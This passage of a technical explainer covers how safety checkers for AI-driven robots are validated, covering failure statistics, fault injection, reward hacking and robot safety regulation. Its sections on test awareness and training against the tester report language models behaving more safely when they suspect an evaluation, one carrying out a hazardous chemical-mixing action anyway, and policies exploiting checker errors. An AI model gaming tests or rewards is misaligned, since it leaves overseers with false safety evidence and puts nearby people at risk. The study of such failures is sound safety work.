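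A hundred such robots would together miss ten unsafe actions a day. Retries raise the risk. If a planner proposes another unsafe action after each rejection, and the tester's misses are independent, the chance that at least one of ten attempts passes is 1 − 0.99^10, or nearly 10%.

### Comparing verdicts with labels

To measure these rates, engineers need cases whose right answer they know. Missed violations are the harder error to count, because they are rare and nothing draws attention to them. The robot in the example produces 300 unsafe actions in a month, and someone would have to find them among 300,000 actions. If the tester had caught 297 of them, the 95% confidence interval for its catch rate would run from 97.1% to 99.7%. The tester could therefore be missing anywhere from about one unsafe action a month to about two a week.

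Engineers can save time by constructing the unsafe cases. *SayDo* (Alt, 2026) tested language models that control a simulated robot, and paired each of eleven hazardous tasks with a harmless version. In one task, the only free place to put a knife is a child's toy box, and the harmless version replaces the knife with a wooden spoon. Pairs like this would also suit tests of a safety check, since a check that rejects both versions is not responding to the danger.

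A single agreement figure can hide which kind of error a tester makes. *SayDo* uses a language model to judge written answers, and Alt checked 50 of the model's verdicts by hand. Alt agreed with 48 of them, or 96%. But the model had labelled only three of the 50 answers unsafe, and two of those three verdicts were wrong. Alt acknowledges that the sample gives little evidence about the model's unsafe verdicts.

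An agreement rate also needs a baseline. *SceneSmith* (2026) describes software that builds simulated rooms and an automatic evaluator that checks whether a robot has finished its task. The evaluator's verdicts matched people's in 299 of 300 cases. Assuming no task was complete at the start, only 28 of those cases were successes, so an evaluator that always returned "not done" would have matched people's verdicts 91% of the time.

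### How many trials

If the true failure rate is p, the probability of seeing no failure in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still compatible with a clean record at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

For 300 trials, p is about 1%. A tester with a perfect record over 300 trials could therefore still fail once in every 100 cases like them. Lower rates require many more trials:

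| Failure rate to rule out | Failure-free trials needed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | about 300 |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 |
| 1 in a million | about 3 million |
| 1 in a billion | about 3 billion |

At one trial a minute, day and night, 3 million trials take 5.7 years. A single failure raises the number needed to about 4.7 million.

*Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2025) cites target failure rates of one in a billion flight hours for aircraft and one in 10,000 items for robots that handle objects. A robot that handles 10,000 items a day would meet the second target even if it failed once a day, which may be acceptable for dropped parcels but not for injuries.

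The formula also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. Three hundred runs past the same shelf in the same light may provide little more evidence than one. Strictly, the count restarts whenever engineers change the tester in a way that could affect its results.

### Searching for rare failures

Simulation makes trials cheaper, and engineers can also make the dangerous ones more common. In *importance sampling*, they simulate a rare condition far more often than it occurs and then correct for this. Suppose a person steps out of a blind corner on one warehouse trip in 10,000. The engineers simulate 10,000 trips and make it happen on half of them. Each of these trips gets the weight

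(1/10,000) / (1/2) = 0.0002.

If 50 of them end in a collision, the estimated rate is 50 × 0.0002 / 10,000, or one collision in a million trips. Ordinary sampling would need tens of millions of trips for similar precision.

The result scales with the assumed frequency, so if people step out on one trip in 1,000, the true rate is ten times as high. The search also reveals little about dangers the engineers did not think of. No one stepped out in the other 5,000 simulated trips, and even if none of those trips ended in a collision, that would rule out only a combined rate above about 600 in a million from all other causes.

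*Splitting* estimates the probability of a rare event in stages. Suppose a robot comes within 1 m of a person on 1% of trips, within 0.5 m on 1% of those, and makes contact on 1% of those. Contact then occurs on one trip in a million, but engineers can estimate the probability of each stage with a few thousand runs by restarting the simulation from states saved at the previous stage. This works for dangers that build up gradually, but not for sudden ones, such as a box dropping without warning, because they have no earlier stages to restart from.

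Some searches look for the worst case. They can prove that a tester has a weakness, but they don't give a failure rate because they select for bad cases.

### Availability and credibility

In their September 2026 survey, Wan and colleagues use the word *verifier* for anything that scores a robot's behaviour, which includes testers. They compare about 150 verifiers on two properties. *Availability* is higher when verdicts cost less, come earlier and can be requested more often. *Credibility* is how much a high score tells us about the task. The survey sorts verifiers by who or what supplies the judgement:

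| Source of the judgement | Availability | Credibility |
|---|---|---|
| A person | Slow and costly | Closest to the purpose of the task, though people can disagree |
| Written rules and formal conditions | Cheap and repeatable once the state is known | Strong if the rule, state estimate and motion model are right |
| A trained model | Cheap and frequent, across many tasks | Depends on the training data and the new situation |
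| The policy's own signals | Almost free | Indirect, because the signals describe the policy |

Wan and colleagues conclude that credibility falls as availability rises, hence the title *No Free Checker*.

The evidence supports a tendency, not a general law. The survey doesn't measure either property on a common scale, so its ranking is a judgement based on reading the literature. Written rules also don't fit the ranking neatly. The braking filter that Römer and colleagues built checks an arm a thousand times a second, and within its assumptions its guarantee is stronger than the judgement of a person watching. But someone first has to model the arm, measure its brakes and supply good positions for the people nearby. Wan and colleagues say that credibility is least often established for the last two families, which doesn't show that it is low.

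A later benchmark, *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), supports part of the claim. It tested 27 learned evaluators on 1,117 videos of real robots. The best final scores were good enough to rank complete runs. Scores given during a run were less reliable because they tracked how far the run had progressed more closely than whether the task's conditions held. No evaluator signalled that the camera view needed for a decision was missing, which is a serious weakness in a safety tester.

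### Three ways to validate a verifier

Wan and colleagues found three ways in which researchers validate verifiers:

- They compare its verdicts with a fixed reference, usually human labels.
- They train a policy on its scores and measure how good the policy becomes.
- They search for behaviour that scores well but is actually bad.

The first is by far the easiest, but it covers only the kind of behaviour in the labelled set. One verifier was eight percentage points less accurate on videos generated by a world model than on recordings of the same tasks. The second takes a lot of resources because it requires a training run. For the third, the survey found no shared benchmark for robots, and every agreement rate it collected was measured on behaviour that nobody had selected to fool the verifier.

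The survey proposes nine metrics. Six are for verifiers that choose among existing runs:

- the number of independent runs behind each rate
- false passes and false refusals, counted separately
- the type of run, such as human-controlled, scripted or produced by the policy
- agreement with human labels, and between two human labellers
- calibration, meaning how well scores match observed success rates
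- the change in error on a robot body that was absent from training

The other three are for verifiers used in training or as a gate before execution, where a policy or planner may find the weak spots:

- the share of an improvement in score that independent verifiers confirm
- the change in the verifier's error between the start and end of training
- the false passes that a deliberate search finds

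Researchers already have the numbers needed for most of the first group. A tester that runs before execution also needs a figure for its longest response time. Wan and colleagues list speed as a requirement for such gates but leave it out of the nine.

### Injecting faults with EAST

One way to test a check is to cause the problem it should detect. *EAST* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2026) does this in *digital twins*, simulated copies of a robot and its surroundings. The team reviewed 15 papers on robot safety and turned the reported dangers into eight faults. The software can hide the target in the camera image, remove it from the instruction, or swap two roles in the instruction. It can also move an object, change its friction, override the gripper, delay an arm, or make one hand release an object before the other is ready.

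EAST works in three stages:

1. It generates a list of tests, removes impossible and duplicate ones, and fixes the order before the first run.
2. It runs each test and checks that the fault really took effect. If the record can't show this, the test is invalid.
3. It applies safety rules to the whole recorded run and judges task success separately.

Tian and colleagues tested two learned policies on six simulated tasks, which allowed 74 combinations of task, policy and fault. They compared EAST with a method that picks valid faults at random and one that always applies the first suitable fault. Each method had 600 attempts, divided into five rounds.

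| Method | Valid tests | Tests with a safety violation | Task completed despite a violation | Combinations tried per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAST | 515 | 182 (35.3%) | 82 | 74 |
| Random faults | 546 | 197 (36.1%) | 93 | 59–63 |
| First suitable fault | 600 | 248 (41.3%) | 106 | 12 |

EAST's advantage is coverage, as it produced valid evidence for 63 of the 74 combinations in every round. But it did not find more violations, and it exposed only 27 distinct patterns of failure, compared with 39 for random faults. Engineers who want to find as many kinds of failure as possible might therefore combine EAST with random faults.

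In one of the unsafe successes, EAST changed "place the container on the plate" to "place the plate on the container". The robot released the container too far from the plate, then completed the original task. A check of the final state alone would have passed the run.

Tian and colleagues also tested their own rules on 1,600 control runs in which the injected change had no effect, and the rules raised no false alarms. These runs don't measure how often the rules miss violations. The violation rates also depend on the faults injected. One fault, the early release, led to a violation in all 200 runs of one experiment, so it may leave a policy no chance to react.

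EAST tests policies, but engineers could introduce the same faults with a safety filter switched on. Hiding an obstacle from the filter's camera would show whether the filter detects that its camera data is poor.

### Guards in Inspect Robots

Experiments on real robots need safety checks because the model under study may break the equipment. *Inspect Robots* (Leet, Menon and colleagues, 2026) presents open-source software for such experiments. The model proposes one or more actions, and a series of *guards* checks each action before the robot executes it. A guard can change the action, or reject it and end the trial. One common guard limits commands to what the hardware can do, and another limits how far the robot moves in a single action. Researchers choose the guards, so they can allow the unsafe behaviour they want to study and still block anything too dangerous.

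Leet and colleagues gave six language models control of a two-armed robot and tested each model 20 times on each of four unsafe instructions. Four of the models refused to stab a baby doll in most trials. The other three instructions were to put a can of compressed air on a burner, a screwdriver in a toaster and a lithium battery in water, and no model refused any of them more than once. A model that never refused in 20 trials could still have a true refusal rate of up to 14%, but the contrast with the doll is large.

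The guard in these trials only kept commands within the robot's operating limits. Moving a can to a burner is well within those limits, so it would not trigger the guard. Detecting this danger would require the kind of semantic check described in the section on learned criteria. The experiment measured the models' refusals and did not report error rates for the guards.

### From simulation to the real robot

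Most of the figures in this section so far come from simulation, and whether they carry over to the real world depends on what a test measures. *VagueBench* (2026) ran 270 trials in which real robots followed instructions with parts of the context left out. The omissions harmed performance much more than in simulation, and the paper concludes that simulated results often significantly overestimate performance on real robots. However, *ENACT* (2025) found no significant gap when a model answered questions about real rather than simulated scenes.

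*Does VLA Even Know the Basics?* (2026) made simulated scenes look more realistic and found only a limited effect on robot policies in the categories it tested, so realistic images may not be the main difficulty. According to *R2S-Eval* (2026), mismatches in contact, detection and control remain hard to reproduce. Simulation may therefore be more reliable for testing a tester's distance formula than for testing whether a box will slip.

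*Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (2026) recommends accepting a simulated score only once it agrees with real trials. SureSim, a method Wan and colleagues describe, uses a few real trials to correct many simulated ones. Suppose 10,000 simulated runs give a violation rate of 2%. Engineers repeat 100 of them on the real robot and find violations in 5, compared with 3 in the matching simulations. They add the difference of two percentage points and estimate 4%. With so few real trials, the correction is very uncertain, and a retrained policy needs a new correction.

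### When a scene looks like a test

A model that recognises a simulation may behave better there than in real use. Alt and colleagues, the founders of Convergent Robotics, cite this as a reason to test on real robots from the beginning. They also note that real tests are slow and expensive, and that many dangerous situations would be unethical to stage.

*SayDo* reports early measurements of how often models suspect a test. Where the models' reasoning was visible, it suggested suspicion in 19% of the hazardous tasks they answered in a single response, but in only 6% of those where they controlled the robot step by step. They rarely remarked that the scene was simulated, although the images did not look like photographs. Earlier versions of the benchmark presented the hazard at once, which aroused more suspicion, so Alt now puts one or two ordinary tasks first.

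Unsafe behaviour was less common in runs where the model suspected a test. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which accounted for most of these runs, acted unsafely in 24% of them and in 39% of its other runs. Suspicion may not be the cause, since an obvious hazard could both make the model suspect a test and make refusal easier. In one run, the model noted that it was in a simulated evaluation but still mixed two dangerous chemicals.

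If suspecting a test lowered a model's unsafe rate by 15 percentage points in 6% of runs, the average would fall by only about one point. The true effect could be larger, because models may not write down what they suspect, and the two GPT models rarely returned any reasoning. The tester would also have more unsafe proposals to catch in use than tests predicted. If a model makes 16 a day instead of the expected 10, the tester in the first example misses one about every six days instead of every ten.

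Simulated control was still far more informative than text questions. Across six models, 14% of runs were unsafe when Alt asked what a robot should do, compared with 47% when the models controlled the simulated arm. The three open-weight models accounted for the increase.

### Training against the tester

Developers can use a tester's score as a reward, so that the policy learns to propose safer actions. This is risky because training favours any action that scores well, including unsafe actions that the tester wrongly scores as safe. Suppose a tester measures only the distance between the gripper and people, and in one run in 1,000 the robot swings its elbow close to someone's head. Because these runs get a perfect score and are also faster, training makes them more common until they make up half of all runs. The tester's error rate is then 50% on the new policy's runs, although it is still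 0.1% on the original recordings.

When a policy can exploit a checker's errors, its score can keep rising while its true performance stalls or falls. Researchers call this *reward hacking*. Random errors are less harmful because they do not consistently reward any one behaviour. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on language models, includes an experiment in which training still worked when 40% of the verdicts were flipped at random, although another model collapsed at 30%.

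*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measured this for written answers to medical questions. It used an independent panel to check the criteria that a policy had newly learned to satisfy according to its training verifier. With a weak verifier, the panel rejected about 39% of them early in training and about 25 percentage points more by the end. With a stronger verifier, the panel's rejection rate stayed between 15% and 21%. A better tester therefore helps, but even the stronger verifier counted some criteria as met when the panel did not.

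The evidence from robots is more limited. Liang and colleagues cite a study on a real robot in which learned reward models overrated unsafe behaviour that people rejected. They also cite CriticHack, in which training against a fixed learned reward could raise both task success and the number of runs that used the wrong object. Measuring only task success would have missed the increase in wrong-object runs.

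Wan and colleagues propose scoring the policy before and after training with both the training verifier and a panel of verifiers not used in training. If the training verifier's score rises by 30 points and the panel's by 6, the panel confirms only a fifth of the improvement. The panel needs different weaknesses from the training verifier, just as a tester needs different weaknesses from its proposer. In the elbow example, ten testers that all measure the gripper would be no better than one.

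Developers can also train the policy without using the tester that checks the robot's actions before execution. They still need to measure the tester's errors again on the new policy's actions, because the error rate measured on the old policy's actions may not apply.

### Proof, statistics and a limit on the remaining risk

Engineers can prove that a tester's code does what its specification requires. For the warehouse robot, such a proof could show that the program brakes whenever the measured clearance is less than the calculated stopping distance. It would cover every possible input, including those that cause rounding errors no trial triggered. It would not show that the brakes can slow the robot at 1.6 m/s², that the measured clearance is correct, or that the specification includes every danger.

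Trials can reveal such problems because they test the sensors, brakes and software together. However, it takes many trials to show that a failure rate is low, and the result may not hold if future conditions differ from those in the tests.

A proof that the whole robot is safe in every possible situation would avoid both weaknesses, but He and colleagues point out that nobody has managed this even for a car in real traffic. They argue instead for *provable probabilistic safety*, which means proving that the remaining risk is below a chosen threshold θ:

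E[f(x)] < θ.

Here x is a situation drawn from those the robot will meet, and f(x) is 1 if the robot fails in it and 0 otherwise, so the average E[f(x)] is the failure rate.

The proposal combines proofs with trials. Suppose engineers can prove that the robot is safe on 99% of its trips, those in clear and well-mapped aisles. The overall failure rate then stays below one in a million if the robot fails on fewer than one in 10,000 of the remaining trips. Supporting that claim takes about 30,000 failure-free trials of the remaining kind, instead of 3 million.

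If these trials take place in simulation, the engineers must also allow for its errors. He and colleagues show that the risk is below θ if

observed failure rate + sampling error + robot error + environment error < θ.

The robot error is how far the failure rate could be off because the simulated robot behaves differently from the real one. The environment error is how far it could be off because the simulated surroundings differ from the real ones. Suppose no failures occur in simulation, and the errors are at most 1 in a million for sampling, 2 for the robot and 3 for the environment. The failure rate is then at most 6 in a million, so the robot would meet a threshold of 10 but not one of 5. More simulated trips would not help with the lower threshold, because they reduce only the sampling error, and the other two errors already add up to 5.

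He and colleagues offer a research plan and have not certified a complete robot this way. They suggest several ways to estimate the two simulation errors, such as comparing simulated and real runs and refining the simulation where they differ most. Without other knowledge about those errors, however, showing that they are at most a few in a million could take about a million real trips, which the simulation was meant to avoid.

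## Who approves a robot and its tester

A robot's manufacturer assesses it against the law and the relevant standards, and the company that installs it assesses the finished workplace. Most robots need no government permit before use, and an outside body examines the design only if the law or a customer requires it.

### From a hazard to a safety function

Suppose a manufacturer wants to sell the warehouse robot from the earlier sections. Its engineers begin with a *hazard analysis*, a list of the ways the robot could hurt someone during its intended use or any reasonably foreseeable misuse. For example, the robot might drive into a person, trap a hand against a shelf, tip over, or drop a box. The engineers first remove the hazards they can through design, for example by limiting the motors' power. For the remaining risks, they add *safety functions*, which detect a dangerous condition and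 bring the robot to a safe state. One might brake the robot whenever a person comes within the protective separation distance.

*Functional safety* is the part of a machine's safety that depends on automatic protection working when needed. ISO 13849, a standard for machine control systems, grades safety functions by *performance level*, from a (lowest) to e (highest). Engineers choose the level based on how severe the injury could be, how often people are exposed to the hazard, and whether they could usually get out of the way.

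The warehouse robot could seriously injure someone, and people are often in the aisle but can usually step aside, so the function requires level d. If the aisle were too narrow for people to step aside, the function would need level e. If the worst possible injury were a bruise, level c would be enough even in the narrow aisle.

| Performance level | Average time between dangerous failures |
|---|---|
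| a | 10,000 to 100,000 hours |
| b | 100,000 to 330,000 hours |
| c | 330,000 to 1 million hours |
| d | 1 to 10 million hours |
| e | 10 to 100 million hours |

A dangerous failure means that the function would not work if someone needed it. It leads to an accident only if a person steps in the way before a self-test or a technician finds the fault. A hundred robots each running 5,000 hours a year accumulate 500,000 hours annually, so at the weak end of level d the fleet would average one dangerous failure every two years.

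The level applies to the whole chain from sensor to brakes. Suppose the laser scanner has 0.3 dangerous failures per million hours, the controller 0.1 and the brakes 0.4. The total is 0.8, which is within level d. If the function also depends on a camera unit with 0.5, the total rises to 1.3, which is level c. So a robot doesn't reach a high level just because it uses a chip sold as suitable for that level. Besides the failure rate, there are also requirements for backup channels, self-tests and a controlled development process.

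IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems, has a similar scale of safety integrity levels (SIL). For functions in frequent use, SIL 2 covers the same range as level d, and SIL 3 the same range as level e.

### Why learned models usually stay outside

These failure rates describe hardware that breaks at random. A learned model that mistakes a crouching person for a box will repeat the mistake whenever it receives the same image, even when all the hardware is working. For ordinary software, the standards control such errors through the development process, in which reviewers trace each requirement to particular lines of code. A neural network has no lines of code that a reviewer could match to a requirement such as "detect a crouching person".

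Operating experience could provide the missing figure, but only slowly. Showing that a model fails dangerously less than once per million hours takes about 3 million hours of operation without such a failure, or 3.4 years with 100 robots running day and night.

Manufacturers therefore usually let the learned model propose movements and rely on a conventional scanner, safety controller and brakes to stop the robot. Only this conventional system needs a performance level. It could include the stopping-distance test from the collision section. A learned spill detector would run alongside it, but the engineers would claim no risk reduction from the detector.

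This separation is becoming less strict. *Nvidia introduces Halos for Robotics to bridge the physical AI safety gap* (Dotson, 2026) reports that NVIDIA launched a package of computing hardware and safety software for robots in June 2026. According to NVIDIA, a simple program makes the final safety decision on an isolated part of the chip with its own power and clock. However, that program can use information from a learned model that monitors the site through fixed cameras.

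NVIDIA's example is a driverless forklift that loads trailers. Its onboard sensors can mistake the trailer walls for obstacles, which makes the forklift move very slowly or stop. When the forklift is inside the trailer and the cameras detect nobody in the loading area, the program temporarily switches off the onboard protection. It switches the protection back on if a worker enters the area or a monitor detects that the images have become unreliable.

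A camera system that can switch off the forklift's existing protection is part of the safety function, because a worker the cameras miss may have no other protection. A system that could only add stops would leave the existing protection in place. The monitor can detect a blocked camera or a failed light, but a model can also miss someone in a clear, ordinary image. NVIDIA reports that the certifier TÜV Rheinland inspected the safety concept, which is less than certifying an installed system. NVIDIA does not report how often the system misses people.

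### The safety case

A *safety case* is a document that explains why a robot is safe enough for a stated use. It consists of claims, evidence, and arguments that connect the two. For example, the manufacturer might claim that the robot always stops within 0.95 m, and offer 200 braking tests as evidence. It might then argue that everyday braking should be no worse, because the tests used the heaviest permitted load on the most slippery permitted floor. If the customer's warehouse has a ramp, this argument fails, although the test results are still correct.

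A safety case for a robot with a tester has to cover at least four things:

| Subject | Claim | Evidence | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constraints | Every hazard assigned to the tester has a constraint | Hazard analysis, with the matching constraint beside each entry | A new task, such as carrying open liquids |
| Assumptions | The robot reacts within 0.25 seconds and brakes at 1.6 m/s² | Measurements at the limits of load and floor | Worn tyres or a wet floor |
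| Error rates | The tester misses at most 1% of unsafe actions | Labelled trials that its developers did not use for tuning | A proposer that makes different mistakes |
| Fallback | The robot can brake from every accepted state without tipping | A proof, and trials with power and communication faults | A load heavier than the approved limit |

To estimate how often a robot will injure someone, the safety case has to combine the tester's error rate with other figures. Suppose the robot proposes 10 unsafe actions a day and the tester misses 1% of them. If one missed action in 1,000 injures someone, a single robot causes an injury about every 27 years, but a fleet of 100 causes one every 100 days. The safety case needs evidence for all three figures, because guessing any of them makes the injury estimate a guess too.

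The safety case should also specify what records the robot keeps, so that investigators can tell which claim in the safety case was wrong after a failure. In *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, Ståhl and Romani (2026) imagine a forklift whose AI braking system fails to recognise a colleague stepping out from behind boxes. The driver brakes in time, but no record shows whether the sensors, the training data or the AI system was at fault.

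### Validation, paperwork and installation

Before a robot is sold, engineers validate each safety function on the physical machine. They might unplug a scanner, cut the power mid-turn, cover a camera, or push a dummy into the robot's path. They then put the results in a technical file with the hazard analysis, calculations, software versions and operating limits. In the European Union, the manufacturer signs a declaration of conformity and attaches the CE mark. The mark is based on the manufacturer's own judgement unless the law requires an outside assessment.

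The installer needs to assess the robot separately because a robot that was safe at the factory may be dangerous in a particular building. The installer checks the floor, measures the stopping distance there and sets speed limits for each zone. The industrial robot standard ISO 10218 is divided the same way, with Part 1 covering the robot's design and manufacture and Part 2 covering its installation in a workplace.

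The Robot Report's *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul* (2025) describes the standard's latest edition, which took nearly eight years to produce. The new edition states functional safety requirements that the previous one only implied. It also introduces new robot classes, each with its own functional safety requirements and test methods, and adds requirements for cybersecurity where it affects safety. For example, an intruder who can raise the tester's speed limit can invalidate the whole safety case.

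### Rules in force and in preparation

A standard is voluntary unless a law or contract makes it binding. In the EU, a *harmonised* standard is one officially listed under a particular law. Manufacturers may choose another method, but authorities presume that a product following the standard meets the legal requirements it covers.

| Rule | Status in early December 2026 | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
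| ISO 10218:2025, industrial robots | Published | Voluntary by itself |
| ISO 25785-1, balancing robots | Committee draft at last report, in mid-2026 | None yet |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Applies from 20 January 2027 | Binding |
| AI requirements for EU machinery | Due to apply by 2 August 2028 | Binding once they apply |
| Six Chinese technical standards for humanoids | Approved, effective 1 April 2027 | The perception standard is a recommendation |
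| Nine further Chinese humanoid standards | Proposals to begin drafting, open for comment | Mandatory if adopted |

By mid-2026, ISO had started consulting its committee on the draft standard for balancing robots. The draft's requirements may still change, because a draft normally has to pass a wider vote among national standards bodies before publication. DIN's *Safety requirements for industrial mobile robots with actively controlled stability* lists a planned European version, begun in January 2026. Until the standard is published, a certifier can assess a humanoid's emergency stop under the general standards but has no agreed limit on how often the robot may fall.

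### When EU law requires an outside body

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), or Machinery Regulation, replaces a 2006 directive. It takes effect on 20 January 2027, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026). A European Parliament summary lists six product categories that need an outside assessment. Four are mechanical, such as vehicle lifts. The other two are safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning", and machines with such a system built in.

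The warehouse robot falls outside these two categories if a learned policy only proposes its movements and conventional equipment provides all the protection. If a learned detector decides when to brake, an outside body may have to assess it. This gives manufacturers a financial reason to keep learned models out of the safety function. But a robot with a new and unpredictable policy might then reach the market without any outsider examining it.

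The meaning of "self-evolving" is also uncertain because the regulation doesn't define it (Cristal Standards, 2025). It could cover only systems that continue to learn after deployment, or it could include the far more common models that finish learning before sale. Under the narrow reading, a manufacturer could approve its own learned person detector as long as the model no longer changed. That reading is closer to the regulation's wording, but the broad one better addresses the danger, since a model that has stopped learning can still miss people.

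The EU's AI Act would have added duties for AI safety components. The Digital Omnibus on AI, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed those duties to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products and largely removed machinery from the Act's direct scope. The European Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, on subjects such as risk management, training data, record-keeping, human oversight and the reporting of serious incidents.

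Ståhl and Romani, writing for the European Trade Union Confederation, object that workers could wait until 2028 for safeguards whose content nobody yet knows. EUROGIP, a French occupational risk body, replies in effect that the aim is to reorganise the duties, not abolish them, and that the general safety requirements for machines still apply. It agrees that much depends on the Commission's text.

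The move itself doesn't lengthen the wait, because the AI Act's duties for AI in products would also have begun in August 2028. But those duties would have started automatically even if the Commission was late, whereas the duties for machinery need a further legal act. Once adopted, that act takes effect only if neither the Parliament nor the Council objects, according to the amended text reproduced in *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*.

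Manufacturers may use harmonised standards written for the AI Act in the meantime, but few exist. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that the European standards bodies missed two deadlines in 2025. They had published one standard, on quality management, and were still developing the rest. Alt and colleagues write that engineers also lack good technical solutions for several of the Act's requirements, including monitoring, oversight and robustness.

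### China's plans for humanoids

China is developing standards for humanoid robots. Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026) describes a draft government plan, published in August, with a target date of 2028. The plan covers testing methods, capability grades, safety and a unique identifier for each robot.

The six standards already approved cover general rules, perception, decision-making, motion control, task operation and simulation platforms, according to Gasgoo's *Daimon Robotics Participates in Drafting 6 National Standards for Humanoid Robots* (2026). The perception standard sets common terms for function and performance, which should make robots easier to compare. It is a recommendation and does not by itself determine whether a robot may be sold.

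The nine mandatory standards are at a much earlier stage. On 2 December 2026, China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) proposed projects to write them. Its notice, *关于公开征求《人形机器人 电气安全要求》等9项强制性国家标准制修订计划项目意见的公示* (2026), invites comments from 3 to 9 December. One project covers electrical safety and another covers mechanical safety, but neither sets limits for manufacturers yet.

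Xinhua's *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求* (2026) gives more detail on a third project, which covers ethical design. The proposed standard would require each robot to carry a code that nobody can alter, to remind people that it is a robot, and to obtain the user's confirmation before intimate physical contact. For a tester, the last requirement would become a constraint that takes consent as its input instead of force or distance.

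Two days earlier, the science ministry had issued ethical guidelines for developing intelligent robots. People's Daily Online's *China releases ethical guidelines for intelligent robot research, development* (2026) lists safety, human oversight and accountability among their principles. Such principles leave the test methods and pass marks to the technical standards.

### Who tests from outside

Outside testers differ in their independence, in what they may examine and in who pays them:

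| Tester | Independence | Access | Incentives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accredited certifier | Separate company, supervised by an accreditation body | Confidential documents, staff and robots | Fees from manufacturers, and a reputation to protect |
| National laboratory | Usually public funding, but may work closely with industry | Mostly what companies share or the laboratory buys | Useful test methods and national policy |
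| Company-run laboratory | Belongs to a supplier | Detailed knowledge of its own products | Sales of the supplier's products |
| New independent group | Chooses its own questions | Products it can buy or borrow | Findings that attract attention and funding |

Certifiers include TÜV Rheinland, TÜV SÜD, UL Solutions, SGS, exida and CertX. They usually have the best access, but they assess a robot against a standard, so they may miss a hazard that both the standard and the manufacturer's analysis omit. The manufacturer also chooses and pays the certifier.

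National laboratories develop tests more often than they approve products. In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology designs test methods for robots. In China, Pujiang National Laboratory helped write the perception standard with the robot makers Unitree, UBTECH and Xiaomi Robotics. Manufacturers know which tests are practical, but they also benefit from tests their robots can pass.

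NVIDIA runs the Halos AI Systems Inspection Lab, which has 43 member companies, including 23 in robotics and four that work on both robots and vehicles. A US body has accredited the lab under ISO/IEC 17020, the standard for inspection bodies. The lab inspects whether a company has integrated NVIDIA's safety components correctly and issues an inspection certificate. The company takes the certificate to an outside certifier, which makes the final decision about the whole system. Agility Robotics is using the lab for its humanoid robot Digit. Dotson reports that Digit works for customers including Amazon and Toyota Motor Manufacturing Canada.

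This arrangement can avoid repeated work, because certifiers don't each have to examine the same chip and operating system. But a flaw that the earlier assessment missed could reach every robot built on the platform. NVIDIA sells the platform, inspects its use and leads the groups responsible for IEC 61508 and a coming standard on AI and functional safety. Accreditation limits this conflict of interest but doesn't remove it, so the outside certifier should test the whole robot as well as read NVIDIA's report.

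The new independent groups include the Physical AI Safety Institute and Convergent Robotics. Convergent Robotics plans *red-teaming*, in which testers try to make a robot behave dangerously. These groups can look for hazards that no standard mentions and publish what they find. They can't compel a manufacturer to provide its robot or logs, and their approval has no legal effect.

Employees have better access than any of these groups but the least independence. In November 2025, Robert Gruendel, a former head of product safety at the humanoid maker Figure, sued the company in a US federal court, alleging that it dismissed him after he warned that its robots were strong enough to fracture a human skull. Figure denied the allegations and said it had dismissed him for poor performance. The suit concerns the dismissal, so it may never establish how safe the robots were. But it illustrates a weakness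 of self-assessment, because outsiders may learn of an internal safety dispute only when it reaches a court.

### Can standards about impact cover general-purpose robots?

Alt and colleagues argue that existing safety standards cover only immediate harm on impact. A robot can also cause harm later or indirectly, for example when a laboratory robot makes and releases a dangerous compound. In *Physical AI commercialization's safety gap*, Hsu (2026) makes the related criticism that robot safety frameworks assume predictable machines in controlled surroundings.

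NVIDIA, by contrast, argues that the development processes and functional safety standards behind its work on self-driving vehicles can be extended to robots. Functional safety standards concern whether a protective function works reliably, so they apply to many kinds of hazard. NVIDIA has a commercial interest in this conclusion, but the technical point is sound, because an emergency stop needs dependable electronics whatever the reason for stopping.

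Alt and colleagues' claim is also too broad. Machinery standards have long covered electric shock, heat, noise and hazardous substances, and the draft for balancing robots addresses all significant hazards within its scope. But the standards lack a way to measure many of the dangers that depend on context. An engineer can list "hands a knife to a child" in the hazard analysis, but no standard gives a limit for it comparable to the 160-newton limit for force on a forearm. A safety function would also need a reliable way to recognise the knife and the child, which probably requires a learned model.

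A manufacturer can avoid much of this problem by seeking approval for a list of tasks rather than for everything the robot can do. The warehouse robot might be approved to move closed boxes of up to 20 kg in areas without public access. Its tester would block other tasks until someone had analysed them. This works in a closed warehouse, although it gives up some of the flexibility that customers pay for. In a home, where tasks and objects change every day, no list could be both complete and useful.

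### Does a model update need fresh approval?

Developers may retrain a robot's policy every few weeks, while an outside assessment can take months. If every update needed an assessment, manufacturers might delay improvements, including those that make the policy safer. The best argument for exempting updates from it is the induction proof in the section on the tester, which holds for any proposer, including an updated policy.

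That argument covers only the hazards included in the proof. Suppose an update lets the warehouse robot carry open cups of hot coffee. The robot still stops in time, but it can now scald someone, and its tester has no constraint on spilling. A policy may also share an image encoder with a learned tester, or supply the tester with information, as in the KNOWS filter. In either case, a new policy can change the tester's verdicts even if nobody has edited the tester.

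An update can also increase the number of unsafe actions a tester misses before the rise in refusals becomes noticeable. The tester from the last section misses 1% of unsafe actions and refuses 1% of safe ones. If an update doubles the unsafe proposals from 10 to 20 a day, the tester misses about 73 a year instead of about 36. Total refusals rise only from about 110 to 120 a day, which could pass for ordinary variation. The increase would stand out over a month, but by then the tester would have missed about six unsafe actions instead of three.

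Anyone who modifies machinery will have to assess the risk under the EU Machinery Regulation, according to Baker McKenzie. A digital change can count as a *substantial modification* if the manufacturer did not plan for it and it creates a new hazard or raises a risk enough to need certain new protective measures. Whoever makes such a change takes on the manufacturer's duties for the affected machine. A software update that the manufacturer planned from the start may therefore fall outside this rule, even if it changes the robot's behaviour considerably.

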